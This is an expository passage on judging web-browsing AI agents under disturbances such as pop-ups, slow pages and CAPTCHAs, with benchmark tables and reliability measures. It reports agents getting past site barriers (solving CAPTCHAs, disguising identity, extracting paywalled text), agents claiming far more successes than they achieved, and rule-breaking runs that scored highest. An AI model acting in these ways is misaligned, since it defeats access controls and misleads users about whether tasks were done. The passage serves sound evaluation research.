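One could hold the agent responsible for a failure if a competent person with the same access and time would have succeeded. Bai and colleagues reason similarly. They tested six kinds of disturbance, and students completed every task under all of them. With pop-ups, the students needed 9.7 steps instead of 7.0. The eight models' average fell from 54.3% of checkpoints to 43.0%. Bai and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked robustness, since the tasks were still easy for people.

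Applied to five common disturbances, the criterion gives these answers:

| Disturbance | What a competent person would do | Is a failed run the agent's fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement with a close button | Close it | Yes |
| Slow page | Wait | Usually, but it depends on the time limit |
| Renamed button | Read the new label and click | Yes, unless the verifier accepts only the old label |
| Sold-out item | Report that it is sold out | Only if the agent doesn't report it or buys something else without asking |
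| CAPTCHA | Solve it | Unclear |

Nobody could buy the sold-out item, so whether an agent "got through" should be judged against the best response that was possible, not against a completed purchase.

For a slow page, the answer depends on what "the same time" means. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a ten-minute limit, and the site adds ten seconds to each step. A person who needs five seconds per step finishes in five minutes. An agent that needs 25 seconds per step takes almost twelve minutes, but would have taken just over eight without the delay. Under the criterion, this counts as the agent's failure, even though the agent would have met the limit on a fast site. If the limit is on steps instead of minutes, the agent's speed doesn't affect the result.

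The phrase "the same access" is also ambiguous. In one of Bai and colleagues' tests, the page's code contained hidden decoys and broken-up text. People still needed 7.0 steps, but the models' average fell to 49.8%. People use the page as displayed, so their success doesn't show that they could have coped with the code. But the models also received screenshots and could have relied on those.

CAPTCHAs are the hardest case, because they are meant to let people through and keep programs out. *AgentHeal* counts it as a violation if an agent solves one for the user, disguises its identity or extracts paywalled text. The user may still solve the CAPTCHA or provide a password. The criterion therefore has to compare the agent with a competent person who has the same permissions, such as an assistant who isn't allowed to pass the barrier alone.

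*AgentHeal* specifies what the agent should do instead. If an exact copy of the blocked page is available from a legitimate source, the agent should use it. If only another version is available, such as the preprint of a journal article, the agent may use that but must say so. If neither is available, it should report the obstacle or ask the user for help. A hotel search could follow the same rules, but if the user asked for a booking on Booking.com, finding the room on another site wouldn't complete the task.

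Under a plain success rate, an agent that breaks these rules and gets the answer scores higher than one that stops and asks. In *AgentHeal*'s recordings of real blocked pages, the 13 models took a prohibited action in 17.7% of runs on average.

How much help an agent may ask for depends on who is there to give it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should meet a higher standard of reliability when they work with less supervision. A user who is watching can solve a CAPTCHA in a few seconds, so asking for help barely delays the task. If the agent is booking a room overnight, the same request leaves the task unfinished until morning.

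### Reporting several figures

Testers don't have to settle every one of these cases to publish useful results. They can report success without disturbances, recovery from disturbances that an agent can overcome, and the share of runs that the site blocked. Suppose two agents each do 1,000 live runs:

| Runs | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 700 undisturbed | 560 (80%) | 630 (90%) |
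| 200 with a disturbance the agent can overcome | 120 (60%) | 50 (25%) |
| 100 blocked | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 680 (68%) | 680 (68%) |

The agents have the same overall success rate, but B is better on calm sites, while A recovers in 75% of the disturbed runs that it would otherwise have completed (0.60/0.80), compared with 28% for B. On a site with more pop-ups than this one, A would do better overall.

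*AgentHeal* reports a similar set of figures. These are the results for three of its models on simulated websites, where each barrier lasts for the whole run:

| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | MiniMax 3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without barriers | 79.9% | 92.9% | 99.1% |
| Success with barriers | 56.9% | 57.8% | 27.1% |
| Found a legitimate alternative when one existed | 27.6% | 52.0% | 42.7% |
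| Reported the problem honestly when none existed | 88.0% | 68.4% | 19.1% |
| Runs with a prohibited action | 5.5% | 11.0% | 28.7% |

MiniMax had the highest success rate of all 13 models without barriers and the second lowest with them. Claude and DeepSeek did about equally well with barriers, DeepSeek because it found alternatives more often and Claude because it was better at recognising when to stop. The simulated search engine is designed to rank misleading pages near the top, so these figures don't predict how often the models would fail on live sites.

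Each figure needs a clear denominator. In the example with agents A and B, A succeeded in 68% of all runs but 76% of the runs that weren't blocked. *WebAnything* (2026), which tests copies of websites, handles a similar problem with two rates, one for the tests it could carry out and one for all the tests it had planned. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) excludes tasks on which the agent never went off course from its recovery rate. Otherwise, an agent that made no mistakes would be scored on recovery when it had nothing to recover from.

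Live runs alone often contain too few disturbances to measure recovery well. If an agent encounters a disturbance it can overcome in 5% of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, only about 32 runs test recovery. A 60% success rate in those runs has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. A tester can get a better estimate by adding disturbances on purpose.

The share of runs that were blocked is harder to interpret, because it depends on the browser and network as well as the website. Someone comparing two AI models can leave out blocked runs if both models used the same connection, but someone choosing a finished product should count them, since its users will have the same browser and may be blocked too.

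Rabanser and colleagues propose a broader set of measures that separates consistency, robustness and predictability from average accuracy. They applied these measures to 15 models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only a little.

One of Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measures is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on one task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On a live site, either the agent or the site can lower the score. An erratic agent that succeeds in 70% of runs on each task gets 0.16, and so does a perfect agent that the site blocks in 30% of runs. This may have affected their results on GAIA, because the agents could browse the web during those tests.

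Robustness to faults is the agent's accuracy with faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1. In the earlier model, S = c[(1 − q) + qr], this ratio equals 1 − q(1 − r). An agent that survives 20% of disturbances scores 0.84 if one run in five is disturbed and 0.20 if every run is. Two robustness scores are comparable only if the faults were equally frequent and severe.

Predictability means that the agent's confidence matches its results. This matters on live sites because a user who knows a booking failed can still make it themselves. In Bai and colleagues' tests, agents claimed more successes than they achieved even on undisturbed sites. Disturbances widened the gap, and when the researchers changed how clicks worked, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

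Rabanser and colleagues average these three measures into an overall score but keep safety separate, because an average can hide rare, serious harm. Rule violations need a separate figure for the same reason. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked 312 runs by coding agents and found that only ten had broken the rules about using data, but those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs.
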